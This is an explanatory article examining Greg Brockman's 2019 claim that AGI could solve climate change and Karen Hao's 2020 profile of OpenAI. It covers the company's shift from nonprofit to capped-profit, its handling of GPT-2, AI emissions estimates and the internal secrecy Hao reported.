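# Greg Brockman's claim that AGI could solve climate change, and Karen Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI

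## OpenAI in 2019 and how the profile came about

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer and a co-founder of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT. In August 2019, when he was its chief technology officer, he told Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was worth building because it could help with problems people had been unable to solve. His first example was climate change. Hao was spending three days at the company to write a profile, which came out in February 2020. According to The Next Web's summary that week, *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Hao found that the company's private conduct did not match what it professed in public.

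OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit less than four years before Hao's visit and promised to share its work. By the time she arrived, it had private investors, a $1 billion deal with Microsoft and a language model it would not fully release. Brockman's climate claim came as OpenAI was raising money to build AGI and had to explain what AGI would be for.

### What OpenAI meant by AGI

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. No system in 2019 came near it. Kahn (2019) explained in the *Fortune* article *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that existing systems were narrow, each able to do only one task, such as playing chess or recognising faces.

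OpenAI described AGI in more than one way. Its charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman, writing for OpenAI (2019) on 22 July, about two weeks before Hao's visit, described a much more capable system. It would master more fields than any one person can, each to the level of a world expert, and would see connections between disciplines that no human could. The difference matters for the climate claim because Brockman's AGI would, by definition, have new ideas. A machine could in principle meet the charter's definition by outperforming people at bookkeeping, programming and most other paid work without having a single idea about energy that a good engineer lacks.

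OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that their guesses varied widely but half of them thought it likely within 15 years, while the wider field was still arguing over whether it was possible at all. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Hao went further and wrote that most experts outside OpenAI doubted anyone could reach it. This was her impression of the field, not a count, but there were clear reasons for doubt. AI research had fallen short of expectations before, and OpenAI (2015) gave an example in its founding announcement. Researchers had once expected work on chess to lead them to the algorithms of human-level intelligence, but it produced only a way to search through a huge number of moves. Deep learning, in which a network adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following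 rules that a programmer wrote, had since done far better at recognising images and translating text. But each new task still took a lot of manual engineering, as Brockman conceded in OpenAI's July post.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed with the doubters that AI needed new ideas. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk, another of the founders, that nobody could yet build it because "we lack key ideas". In July 2017 he listed some that were still missing, including how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, how it could discover underlying causes as a scientist does, and how it could cope with situations unlike any in its training. (OpenAI (2024) released these emails during Musk's lawsuit against it.) But he disagreed with the sceptics about where the ideas would come from. He argued that neural networks were an old and simple idea that had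 been right all along and had only needed faster hardware. History suggested, in his view, that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough computing power to run the relevant experiments in a week or so, much as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

The argument rested on a short run of successes, and it made Sutskever bold. In the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and OpenAI to have solved adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) by the end of the following month. Neither happened on schedule. His narrower claim that larger experiments would keep producing better systems has held up much better.

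### From nonprofit to Microsoft's partner

Brockman came to AI from payments software. He grew up in North Dakota, enrolled at Harvard, moved to MIT and dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, a startup that handles card payments for online businesses. Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe's co-founder John Collison, describes him as the company's first engineer. In *#define CTO*, Brockman says he did the chief technology officer's job there for some time before he got the title.

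His interest in AI was older than that. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he traced it to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, particularly the suggestion that one might build a machine that learns, and teach it, instead of writing out all the answers. Brockman reasoned that a programmer can only write a solution somebody already understands, while a machine that learned might understand solutions no person had found. He was recalling this many years later, but the reasoning already contains the outline of the climate argument.

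Brockman left Stripe in 2015. That August he had dinner with Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman (then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator) and a few others, and he dates the idea of OpenAI to that evening. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It was a nonprofit, at Altman's suggestion, and its stated aim was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to earn a return. It said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

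That last expectation was the first to fail, in 2017, when OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a complicated team video game. Its researchers found that they needed far more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) than they had imagined. Sutskever explained why in an update that June. A big cluster of machines used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but not make any single experiment much bigger, so a university group could still compete with Google. Now engineers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of processors, which made it possible to run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. The smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had become ten to a hundred times larger.

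In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, with equipment costing at most $12 million. But he also wrote that the hardware budget would have to grow exponentially every year, and he thought AGI might be possible for less than $10 billion in hardware. That ceiling was ten times the total the founders had pledged. OpenAI now says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

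A nonprofit was unlikely to raise that. On 21 July 2017 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at a later date, which he wrote as two question marks. The mission statement in OpenAI's filings gave no sign of this proposal. Fortune (2026) found that in the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI still described itself as free of any need for financial return and eager to share its work openly.

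The talks with Musk broke down over control, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. Kahn reported that OpenAI cited a conflict of interest at the time, because Musk's car company, Tesla, was taking a growing interest in AI. In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI said instead that Musk had demanded majority equity and absolute control, and had left when he did not get them. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI gave the second as a party to a lawsuit and chose which emails to publish. Vinod Khosla gave a similar account in *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), saying that Musk had balked at following through on a $1 billion pledge and had insisted on control. Khosla was not neutral either, since his venture firm invested in OpenAI after Musk left. OpenAI had lost its biggest donor just as its costs were about to climb.

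The charter followed later in 2018. OpenAI declared in it that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using a term that lawyers normally apply to what a trustee owes a beneficiary. It promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Two other statements were more important for what came next. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, so the openness of 2015 was now conditional.

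OpenAI invoked that second sentence in February 2019, when it introduced **GPT-2**, a language model trained on eight million web pages simply to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the model could write coherent text for a page or more, and that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse at scale. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version. OpenAI also reported that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

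According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academic language researchers mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Many thought the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. In May OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions in stages, and when Hao arrived in August the public had a model about a quarter of the full size. The argument was still going three weeks later. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built his own copy of GPT-2, objected that withholding the model slowed people working on detection more than people trying to replicate it. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment.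 OpenAI eventually published the whole model. Its caution was probably sincere, but it also brought the company more attention than anything it had done before.

In March 2019 OpenAI created the for-profit company that its leaders had been discussing since 2017. They called it a **capped-profit** company. Investors and employees could earn a return, but only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and everything above that would go to the original nonprofit. For the first investors, OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100. TechCrunch did the sum: on a stake of $10 million, the cap would begin to bite after $1 billion. A limit that high restrains nobody unless the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, which is what OpenAI was telling investors AGI would make it. (The company later said that it would remove the caps, as The Information reported.)

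To safeguard the mission, the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors had to sign documents accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their entire investment. OpenAI had around 100 staff, most of them now employed by the for-profit arm. Altman was chief executive, and Brockman had become chairman of the nonprofit's board as well as chief technology officer. In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of AGI's potential to help with "planetary-scale problems in areas where humanity is failing".

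Microsoft's $1 billion investment followed on 22 July. The two companies agreed to build supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI would move its work there, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling what it invented. Brockman argued in the OpenAI post that building a product was the obvious way to pay for compute but would pull the company away from research, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology instead. He told Kahn that OpenAI could license any given technology but was not obliged to. He also said that Microsoft now owned a significant minority stake and had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, called the whole enterprise a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

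Climate change was the first global challenge Brockman listed in that post, ahead of healthcare and education. Microsoft's press release of the same day has the same list in the same order and nearly the same words, so when he gave Hao the example in August, he was repeating an agreed public line.

### How Hao got in

Hao had been reporting on AI since 2018, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, and she had followed OpenAI closely. In *Empire of AI*, she writes that the GPT-2 decision and the new corporate structure had caused arguments that spread beyond the technology industry, and that she could see the laboratory beginning to influence other researchers and policymakers. Late one night, at her editor's urging, she emailed Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, whom she had interviewed before. She told him that she would be in San Francisco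 for two weeks and that it seemed a good moment in the company's history for a profile.

Clark passed her to the head of communications, who said yes. By Hao's account, OpenAI was ready to reintroduce itself to the public. It had just given up its nonprofit status and its openness, the two things most people knew about it, and a long article in a respected magazine would let its leaders explain why. The Microsoft deal became public after Hao had made her arrangements, so the company had changed somewhat between her request and her visit.

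OpenAI offered Hao three days in the office and interviews with its leadership, but once there she discovered that there were restrictions. Brockman met her when she arrived on 7 August 2019 and told her that the company had never given anyone so much access.

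## What Brockman said AGI would do about climate change

Hao interviewed Brockman and Sutskever together for about 45 minutes, and climate change came up twice. She published the exchange in *Empire of AI* in 2025, so its quotations should be credited to that book, not the 2020 profile. Brockman had expressed his hope publicly well before either appeared, in a July 2019 post for OpenAI. His reasoning is harder to document, because most of it comes from parts of the interview that Hao published almost six years later.

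### The exchange

Hao asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI. Brockman answered that it could help with complex problems that were out of people's reach, and gave climate change and medicine as examples. He said little about climate change except that it was extremely complex, and asked how anyone was supposed to solve it. He said more about medicine, describing a friend with a rare disorder who had worn himself out going from one specialist to another. Brockman expected an AGI to combine all their specialties and spare people like his friend the search.

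Hao then asked why this would take AGI and not just AI. Sutskever replied that people were the bottleneck in solving big global problems, because so many are needed, they communicate and work slowly, and they have bad incentives. He told her to imagine a large network of intelligent computers, all doing medical diagnosis and sharing their results very fast. This was the second medical example in the conversation, and neither man gave one for climate.

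Later Hao asked what harm the technology might do, and Brockman mentioned deepfakes. Hao raised AI's carbon emissions, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had recently tried to measure. Sutskever did not dispute the emissions, but he thought they were worth it because AGI would, among other things, counteract them, though he did not say how. Hao suggested to them that OpenAI was gambling on reaching a beneficial AGI in time to counteract global warming, before building it made the warming worse.

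Brockman did not want to pursue that. He said that the whole field was making progress, that society was already benefiting, and that Microsoft's market value had risen by $10 billion on the day the two companies announced their deal. This was the weakest answer of the interview. Ten billion dollars was about one percent of Microsoft's value, and its shares could gain or lose that much on an ordinary day. A share price also reflects the profits investors expect, and they could have been right about Microsoft's profits without the climate being any better off.

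### What Brockman had said before

Climate change was a fairly new example for Brockman. In his written statement to a House of Representatives hearing in June 2018, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he told Congress to expect advances in "curing disease, life extension, transportation and space travel, and communication" once AGI existed. He did not mention climate change. His closest remark was that future AI might direct self-driving vehicles and drones to deliver supplies during extreme weather. That same week, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he said the technology might be the most positive thing people had ever created, but named no particular problem it would solve.

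Brockman's main example in March 2019 was still health care. *The OpenAI Mission*, which he and Sutskever posted when OpenAI launched its capped-profit company, described a network of computerised doctors with more clinical experience than any person could accumulate, cheap enough for everyone to use. It also compared AGI to a very effective company, which could do great good or great damage, and gave logging companies cutting down rain forests as one example of the damage. The next month, when OpenAI's software played the world champions at Dota 2, Brockman told the audience in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* to look forward to creative assistants and robots that care for the elderly.

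Brockman discussed the environment that spring in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said one would want an AGI to read the whole scientific literature, think about cures for every disease, and work out problems that society has trouble with, such as how to clean up the environment. He suggested it might invent little biodegradable robots that turn ocean debris into harmless molecules. This idea is more specific than anything he told Hao about the climate, though it concerns plastic rather than carbon.

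Brockman also defended being vague. He told Fridman that nobody in 1950 could have predicted Uber, because they would first have had to predict the internet, satellite positioning and a phone in every pocket, and that AGI would change far more than Uber had. That is a fair reason for not being able to say what AGI will invent, but it also counts against saying which problem the invention will solve, since someone in 1950 who could not foresee the smartphone had no grounds for promising that it would fix traffic.

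### Missing knowledge, or cost and politics

Taken together, the two men's answers make an argument with four premises:

1. Climate change is unsolved mainly because it is too complex for people, working as they do now, to solve.
2. An AGI could find solutions that people cannot.
3. Narrower kinds of AI could not find them, or not nearly as well.
4. The solutions would come soon enough, and cut emissions by enough, to outweigh the emissions from building AGI.

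The claim about complexity is partly right. The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) sets out how the world could stop adding carbon dioxide to the air by mid-century. Most of the cuts needed by 2030 could come from technology already on the market, but almost half of the cuts in 2050 would have to come from technology that was still at the prototype or demonstration stage in 2021. So for the first decade engineers mostly know what to build, and the difficulty is getting people to pay for it and governments to allow it. Gaps in technical knowledge matter more later, for example in making steel and cement or flying aircraft without fossil fuel.

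Much of the difficulty in that first decade comes from incentives. A country that closes its coal plants bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including countries that did nothing. Most of the benefit also comes much later than the cost. Economists have understood this problem for decades and know how to design the standard remedy, a carbon tax, but voters in many places have rejected it.

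Sutskever partly recognised this when he told Hao that people have incentive problems. But his network of computers that communicate quickly would remove those problems only among the computers. Governments, oil companies and motorists would still want what they wanted before. To get round them, AGI would have to persuade them or take over some of their decisions. Brockman had raised something like this with Congress in 2018, when he said that AGI might help with international disputes, lawmaking or even "running countries". That would address the real obstacle, but the public would have to accept far more than a better battery. The outcome would also depend heavily on who controlled the AGI, which Brockman told Fridman becomes the most important question once a machine does whatever its operator wants.

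A good reply to all this is that technology can change the incentives. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported in 2022 that the unit cost of solar power had fallen by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2019, and that of lithium-ion batteries by a similar amount. Countries that would never have made a sacrifice for the climate now install solar panels to save money. If an AGI could make low-carbon steel, shipping and winter heating cheaper to the same degree, much of the political problem would go away without anyone having to persuade countries to make sacrifices.

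Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has made this argument with the specifics that Brockman left out. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he suggested that AI might find a much more efficient kind of renewable energy, make fusion work, design a material that captures carbon cheaply from the air, or improve climate models. He thought climate suited AI because the system could probably be given a clear goal in the form of a number to improve.

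This works better for some of his examples than for others. Cheap fusion would displace coal because the buyer of the electricity would save money. A material that captures carbon offers its buyer no such saving, so somebody would still have to agree to pay for it, however cheap it became. People would still disagree about who should pay, though a lower price would make that disagreement easier to settle. People can also give a machine a numerical target for the price of a solar panel or the efficiency of a membrane, but they have not agreed on a number for how much India should cut its emissions compared with the United States.

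Even a cheap invention takes time to spread. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar power did not compete widely with coal until the 2010s. Some of that time went to research, which an AGI might shorten a great deal. The rest went to building factories and power lines and securing subsidies and planning permission. The reply therefore supports the claim that AGI could help with climate change, perhaps enormously, but offers much weaker support for the claim that AGI could solve it.

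### Why AGI and not ordinary AI

Hao's question about AGI and AI was a good one, since OpenAI was raising money for AGI in particular. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies like OpenAI revived interest in the term in the 2010s, first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people's, and later as a marketing device. The institute criticizes the AI industry and wrote this history to make an argument, but a company that sells itself on AGI has an obvious reason to say that less capable AI isn't enough.

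Narrower AI was already of some use in 2019. In 2016 DeepMind had used it to cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 percent. In June 2019, two months before Hao's visit, Rolnick, Donti, Kaack and colleagues published *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a long survey of other possible uses that did not require a machine able to do most human work. These ranged from forecasting the supply of wind and solar power to searching for new battery materials.

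In his testimony to Congress, Brockman arranged AI on a scale from narrow to general, with AGI at the far end. The step before AGI included systems that would devise and carry out chemistry experiments by themselves, and others that would help design infrastructure. If solving climate change requires better catalysts, batteries and power grids, then the systems that could supply them come before AGI on Brockman's scale.

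In his July post, Brockman had promised that AGI would connect disciplines. The argument has some merit for climate change, where a good idea about batteries may fail because of mining, trade law or the way a grid operator sets its prices. The argument he gave Fridman seems stronger. An AGI would be as capable as a human but much more scalable, so one could have as many researchers as one had computers to run them on. On that view, AGI would help even without any insight beyond human reach, because it could raise the number of researchers working on, say, low-carbon cement from a few thousand to a few million.

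A laboratory that only wanted to cut emissions would be foolish to start by building AGI. But OpenAI wanted AGI for many reasons, and if other uses covered the cost, its help with the climate would be almost free. That is a sensible reason to be glad of AGI once it exists. It is less useful as an answer to Hao, who had asked why anyone should spend the billions, because it relies on reasons other than the climate to justify the spending.

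### The emissions figures of 2019

In the study Hao brought up, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the energy used to train several language models and the carbon dioxide emitted as a result. Their most famous estimate was about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly five times what an average American car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. That was for an unusual case, in which software tries thousands of designs for a network before settling on one. For a single training run of BERT, a Google language model, they estimated about two-thirds of a tonne, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

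In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez, Le and colleagues calculated that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate by Strubell and colleagues was 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had assumed average hardware in an average data centre, but Google had used more efficient versions of both, which accounted for a factor of about five. They had also assumed that the software tested full-sized networks, but it had tested small stand-ins, which accounted for a factor of about nineteen. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google and had an interest in a low figure, but several of them had also designed the search, and they had the records, which Google had not published in 2019.

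Hao's concern still holds after the correction. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had emitted about 552 tonnes. Within a year of the interview, OpenAI had trained a single model whose estimated emissions were almost double the greatly exaggerated figure for Google's.

The three of them also discussed data centres. Sutskever called these the biggest consumer of electricity, which was far from true, and Hao put their share at 2 percent of the world's total. Her figure was probably about twice the true one. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi, Lei and colleagues, 2020) put their use at 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, or around 1 percent. It also found that the total had risen by only about 6 percent since 2010, although data centres were doing more than six times as much computing,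 because the equipment had become much more efficient. The paper came out in the same month as the profile, so Hao could not have used it in August. Most of the electricity went on storing files, streaming video and running websites, so neither percentage is much of a guide to how much AI was using in 2019, let alone how much AGI would use.

### If the emissions come first

Hao's objection was about timing. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so whatever OpenAI emitted while developing AGI would keep warming the planet whether or not AGI arrived. To offset this, an AGI would have to remove at least that much carbon or prevent that much from being emitted later. If building AGI emits *E* tonnes and succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful AGI would remove or prevent *B* tonnes, then the attempt is worthwhile on climate grounds alone when *p* × *B* is greater than *E*.

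It was not absurd for Sutskever to say that AGI could offset its own emissions, even if its benefits were modest. The world emitted about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2019. Suppose that building AGI would emit 100 million tonnes, about 180,000 times the figure for GPT-3, and that the AGI would then cut the world's emissions by just 1 percent for ten years. That would save 3.7 billion tonnes, so a chance of success of about 3 percent would be enough to justify the emissions.

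But he and Brockman gave Hao no estimate of any of the three quantities, and the one they knew most about was growing fast. Brockman had told Congress that the computing power behind the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or about elevenfold a year, and that he expected this to continue. More efficient chips would offset only part of that growth. A fair test would also have to include the electricity for running an AGI after training it, and the harm if people used it to find and burn oil more cheaply. It would also have to include what the same billions could have achieved if spent directly on clean energy, where the savings were smaller but much more certain.

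The timing was also a problem. Half of OpenAI's staff thought AGI was likely by about 2034. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had said that holding warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030. If the staff were right, AGI could easily arrive too late to help with those cuts, and people would have to make them with the tools they had. The danger in a promise like Brockman's is that it gives people a reason to wait, and although he did not tell anyone to do so, he gave Hao no reason why they shouldn't.

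Brockman's best defense of the gamble was that the choice to take it wasn't OpenAI's. He told Hao, as he had told Fridman, that AGI was coming whether or not OpenAI built it, and that OpenAI's founders could at most influence the conditions in which it began. If so, OpenAI was responsible for only a little of the extra carbon, because someone else would have emitted most of it anyway. But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If someone else would have built an AGI that helped with the climate, OpenAI cannot offer that help as its reason for building one. It would have to show that its own AGI would come sooner or do more good than a rival's, and judging that requires looking at how OpenAI was run.

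## What the February 2020 profile reported

*MIT Technology Review* published the profile on 17 February 2020. Hao argued that OpenAI's leaders had let competition and a growing need for money erode their founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She accused them of running the company differently from how they described it, but not of breaking the law or building anything dangerous.

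Hao interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, and saw internal documents. Many of the employees would talk only anonymously, because OpenAI had not authorised them to speak or because they feared retaliation. This is solid sourcing for a magazine article, but readers cannot judge the motives of anonymous sources, and contented staff have less reason to confide in a reporter. Her best evidence is what she quoted from documents or saw for herself.

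### Conditions of the visit

OpenAI kept Hao on the ground floor. She could not visit the two floors above, where the desks and robots were, so people came down to her for interviews, and an employee watched her in between. Brockman took her to lunch at a café across the street to get her out of the building during a company-wide meeting.

After the visit, Hao began contacting employees directly, and the head of communications emailed to remind her that every interview request had to go through the press office. Hao refused because she thought people would speak less freely, and the head of communications then told employees to report any approach from her. Jack Clark, a former journalist, later used the company's messaging system to praise colleagues for staying quiet while a reporter was "sniffing around".

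Many companies have such a rule, but OpenAI was asking the public to trust it with a technology it expected to change everyone's life. The rule made it hard for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI deserved that trust.

### Withheld research

Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers routinely publish their software and expect one another to do so. OpenAI at first followed this practice enthusiastically. In 2016 it released Gym for free, a set of simulated tasks on which anyone could train and compare learning programs. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile, contrasts that release with the projects OpenAI was keeping quiet about by 2020.

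The best-known case was GPT-2. Hao sat in on a meeting where the policy team was drafting a follow-up post about the decision. Miles Brundage, a researcher on the team, approved of one passage as part of the "success-story framing". OpenAI insisted to Hao that the decision had been a serious experiment, made after long internal debate. The company said that even if the caution was excessive for GPT-2, it would set a precedent for more dangerous work. It also pointed to its charter, where it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

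That defence holds up for GPT-2. OpenAI had announced the trade-off in April 2018, well before it withheld the model, and it released the full model in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It may have exaggerated the danger, but that would not mean it broke a promise. Brundage's remark shows that the policy team wanted credit for the decision, though the team could still have made it in good faith.

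Some outsiders suspected another motive, that OpenAI was saving its models to license them. It never did this with GPT-2, but in 2020 it released GPT-3 through a commercial service. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI repeated the reasons it gave at the time, that revenue would help pay for research and that it could deal with misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own machines. Both reasons are sensible, but because they supported the same decision, nobody outside the company can tell how much weight each one had.

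Hao's more damaging finding was that OpenAI had kept some research results secret for about six months. The results came from a team called Foresight, which was testing how far existing methods would improve with more data and computing power. OpenAI told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those who left signed nondisclosure agreements. In January 2020 the team posted a paper without the usual publicity.

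The paper was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. They found that a language model's error at predicting text falls in a remarkably regular way as the model grows. If *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *L* is the error, then, given enough data and training,

*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

Doubling the size of a model therefore lowers its error by only about 5 percent, but the pattern held across models of vastly different sizes, and a similar one held for computing power. A laboratory that knew this could estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it, and could ask investors for money with some confidence about what it would buy.

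Hao's sources said OpenAI kept the results quiet because it saw them as its main competitive advantage. When she asked about the secrecy, a spokesperson cited the same sentence of the charter and said OpenAI checked each release for hazards and preferred to publish slowly to understand the risks first.

The charter is a poor defence here. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to publish less for safety and security reasons, but did not mention keeping an edge over rivals. One could argue that the two overlap. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, notes that the charter promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and telling every rival that bigger models reliably work better could well start one. But the spokesperson did not make that argument, and OpenAI published the results anyway, a few months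 after other researchers had posted similar ones. Six months is also not very long, since scientists often withhold a result until the paper is ready. Still, if Hao's sources were right about the motive, this is the clearest breach of principle in the profile.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff later caused a scandal. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, saw one that barred former employees for life from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped those terms after Piper reported on them in 2024. Hao's 2020 profile had already described a milder form of this secrecy.

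Hao also learned of a secret project to train one system on images, text and other data using enormous computing power. OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising route to AGI, and they kept interns out of the meeting where they announced it. The secrecy is weaker evidence against the company, because its promise to share its research did not oblige it to share plans for research it had barely begun.

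### The charter and the pay scale

Brockman knew the charter almost by heart and answered many of Hao's questions by quoting from it. When she asked how OpenAI would compete to reach AGI first without neglecting safety, he agreed that it had to balance the two and said that the charter was its best chance of doing so. The Next Web compared the charter to a religious text, which people can also twist to suit a new purpose, in this case raising revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to Brockman, who had helped to write the charter, but quoting it does not explain how OpenAI would keep to it.

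In mid-2019, soon after creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI's leaders began to base pay partly on how well employees had absorbed the charter. According to a spreadsheet Hao quoted, an employee at level 3 had to "understand and internalize" the charter, one at level 5 had to ensure the team's projects were consistent with it, and one at level 7 had to uphold and improve it and hold colleagues to account.

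Most companies reward sales or output, but OpenAI also based pay on how well employees followed its charter. This could be a sign that it was serious about the charter, though the managers who set pay also judged what counted as following it. An engineer who believed that the Microsoft deal betrayed OpenAI's duty to humanity would have had to say so to the people who had signed the deal and who decided on raises. On paper, the levels gave senior staff some room to object, while junior staff were expected to internalize the charter.

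The looseness of the key terms did not help. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from the company's early days that every employee would give a different answer if asked what AGI was. She added that people also disagreed on what was good for humanity, so leaders could interpret the mission however they preferred. Tying pay to the charter did not break a promise, but it probably made it harder for staff to notice or mention when the company broke one.

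Hao reported that OpenAI's change to a capped-profit company had unsettled many employees, and that the leadership wrote a list of questions and answers to calm them. One question was "Can I trust OpenAI?", and the answer began with "Yes".

### Sharing the benefits

OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and Hao found that its leaders had done little to work out how. Brockman told her that the best analogy was a utility, presumably something like an electricity company that supplies every household. A former employee called the lack of a plan their biggest problem with OpenAI. The most detailed proposal Hao mentioned came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had worked with OpenAI on a report suggesting that AI companies give away a share of their profits. The researchers admitted that they had not settled how this would work.

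OpenAI did have one mechanism for distributing AGI's benefits, a cap on investors' returns that would pass any excess profit to the nonprofit. But according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, critics called the hundredfold limit a ploy to make investors expect exaggerated returns. The cap also left open who would get the money from the nonprofit, and whether money would help people much if AGI had taken their jobs. OpenAI had not broken its promise, since AGI did not exist and there was nothing to distribute, but it had not specified most of what that very large promise would involve.

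Hao connected this to who worked there. OpenAI told her that it had just over 120 employees, of whom 25 percent were female or nonbinary, and that women made up 30 percent of its leadership team. It did not say who counted as leadership. All four of its most senior executives were white men, and nearly all of the 112 or so employees she could identify, mostly through LinkedIn, were white or Asian. At the one lunch where OpenAI let her mix with staff, she sat at the most diverse table and learned that everyone there worked for Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which shared the building.

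She added that the whole field looked like this. The AI Now Institute had found that women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. OpenAI's higher figure covered all employees, including those in communications and office management, so the comparison favours OpenAI. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took diversity seriously and pointed to a programme it had set up in 2018 for people from underrepresented groups. Two of the first eight participants became full-time employees. The most common reason for turning OpenAI down was that it required people to live in San Francisco.

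Hao thought this mattered more at OpenAI than elsewhere because almost nobody from the groups most likely to miss out on AGI's benefits worked there. Her argument has some merit, since a more varied staff would probably have asked sooner what "everyone" meant in practice. But it would not have given the rest of humanity a say in the answer, because well-paid engineers in San Francisco do not represent the countries or communities they come from.

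Brockman agreed that OpenAI would eventually need social as well as technical expertise, but disagreed about the timing. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* quotes him from the profile as doubting that one could "bake in everything you might possibly need" at the start. He wanted to find out first what AGI would look like, then work through its consequences. Inverse concluded that he saw ethics as a topping to add later rather than an ingredient, and compared this to facial recognition, which companies had sold to police departments although it worked worst on people who were not white.

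This reading goes further than what he said. He was objecting to settling everything in advance, and it is hard to write detailed rules for a machine nobody can yet describe. But some of the most important social questions, such as who owns AGI, who decides how people may use it and who keeps the profits, do not depend on what it looks like. OpenAI could no longer put these questions off, because it had begun to answer them in March 2019, when it chose its investors and capped their returns.

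### Public image

OpenAI worked hard on its public image. It produced its research announcements in-house, including the cover art, and began a documentary about one of its projects to rival a film about DeepMind's Go-playing program. It later handed the documentary to an independent production that Brockman and his wife, Anna, were helping to fund. Hao disclosed that she had agreed to appear in it as an unpaid technical commentator.

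Critics had accused the company more than once of overstating its results, and its leaders worried that this would reduce their influence and drive away recruits. In an internal document that Hao quoted, they wrote that OpenAI had to be seen as "the most trusted source" on machine learning and AGI if it wanted to influence governments. They planned to treat other researchers as an audience for their communications, and to change their tone so that "we only antagonize them when we intentionally choose to".

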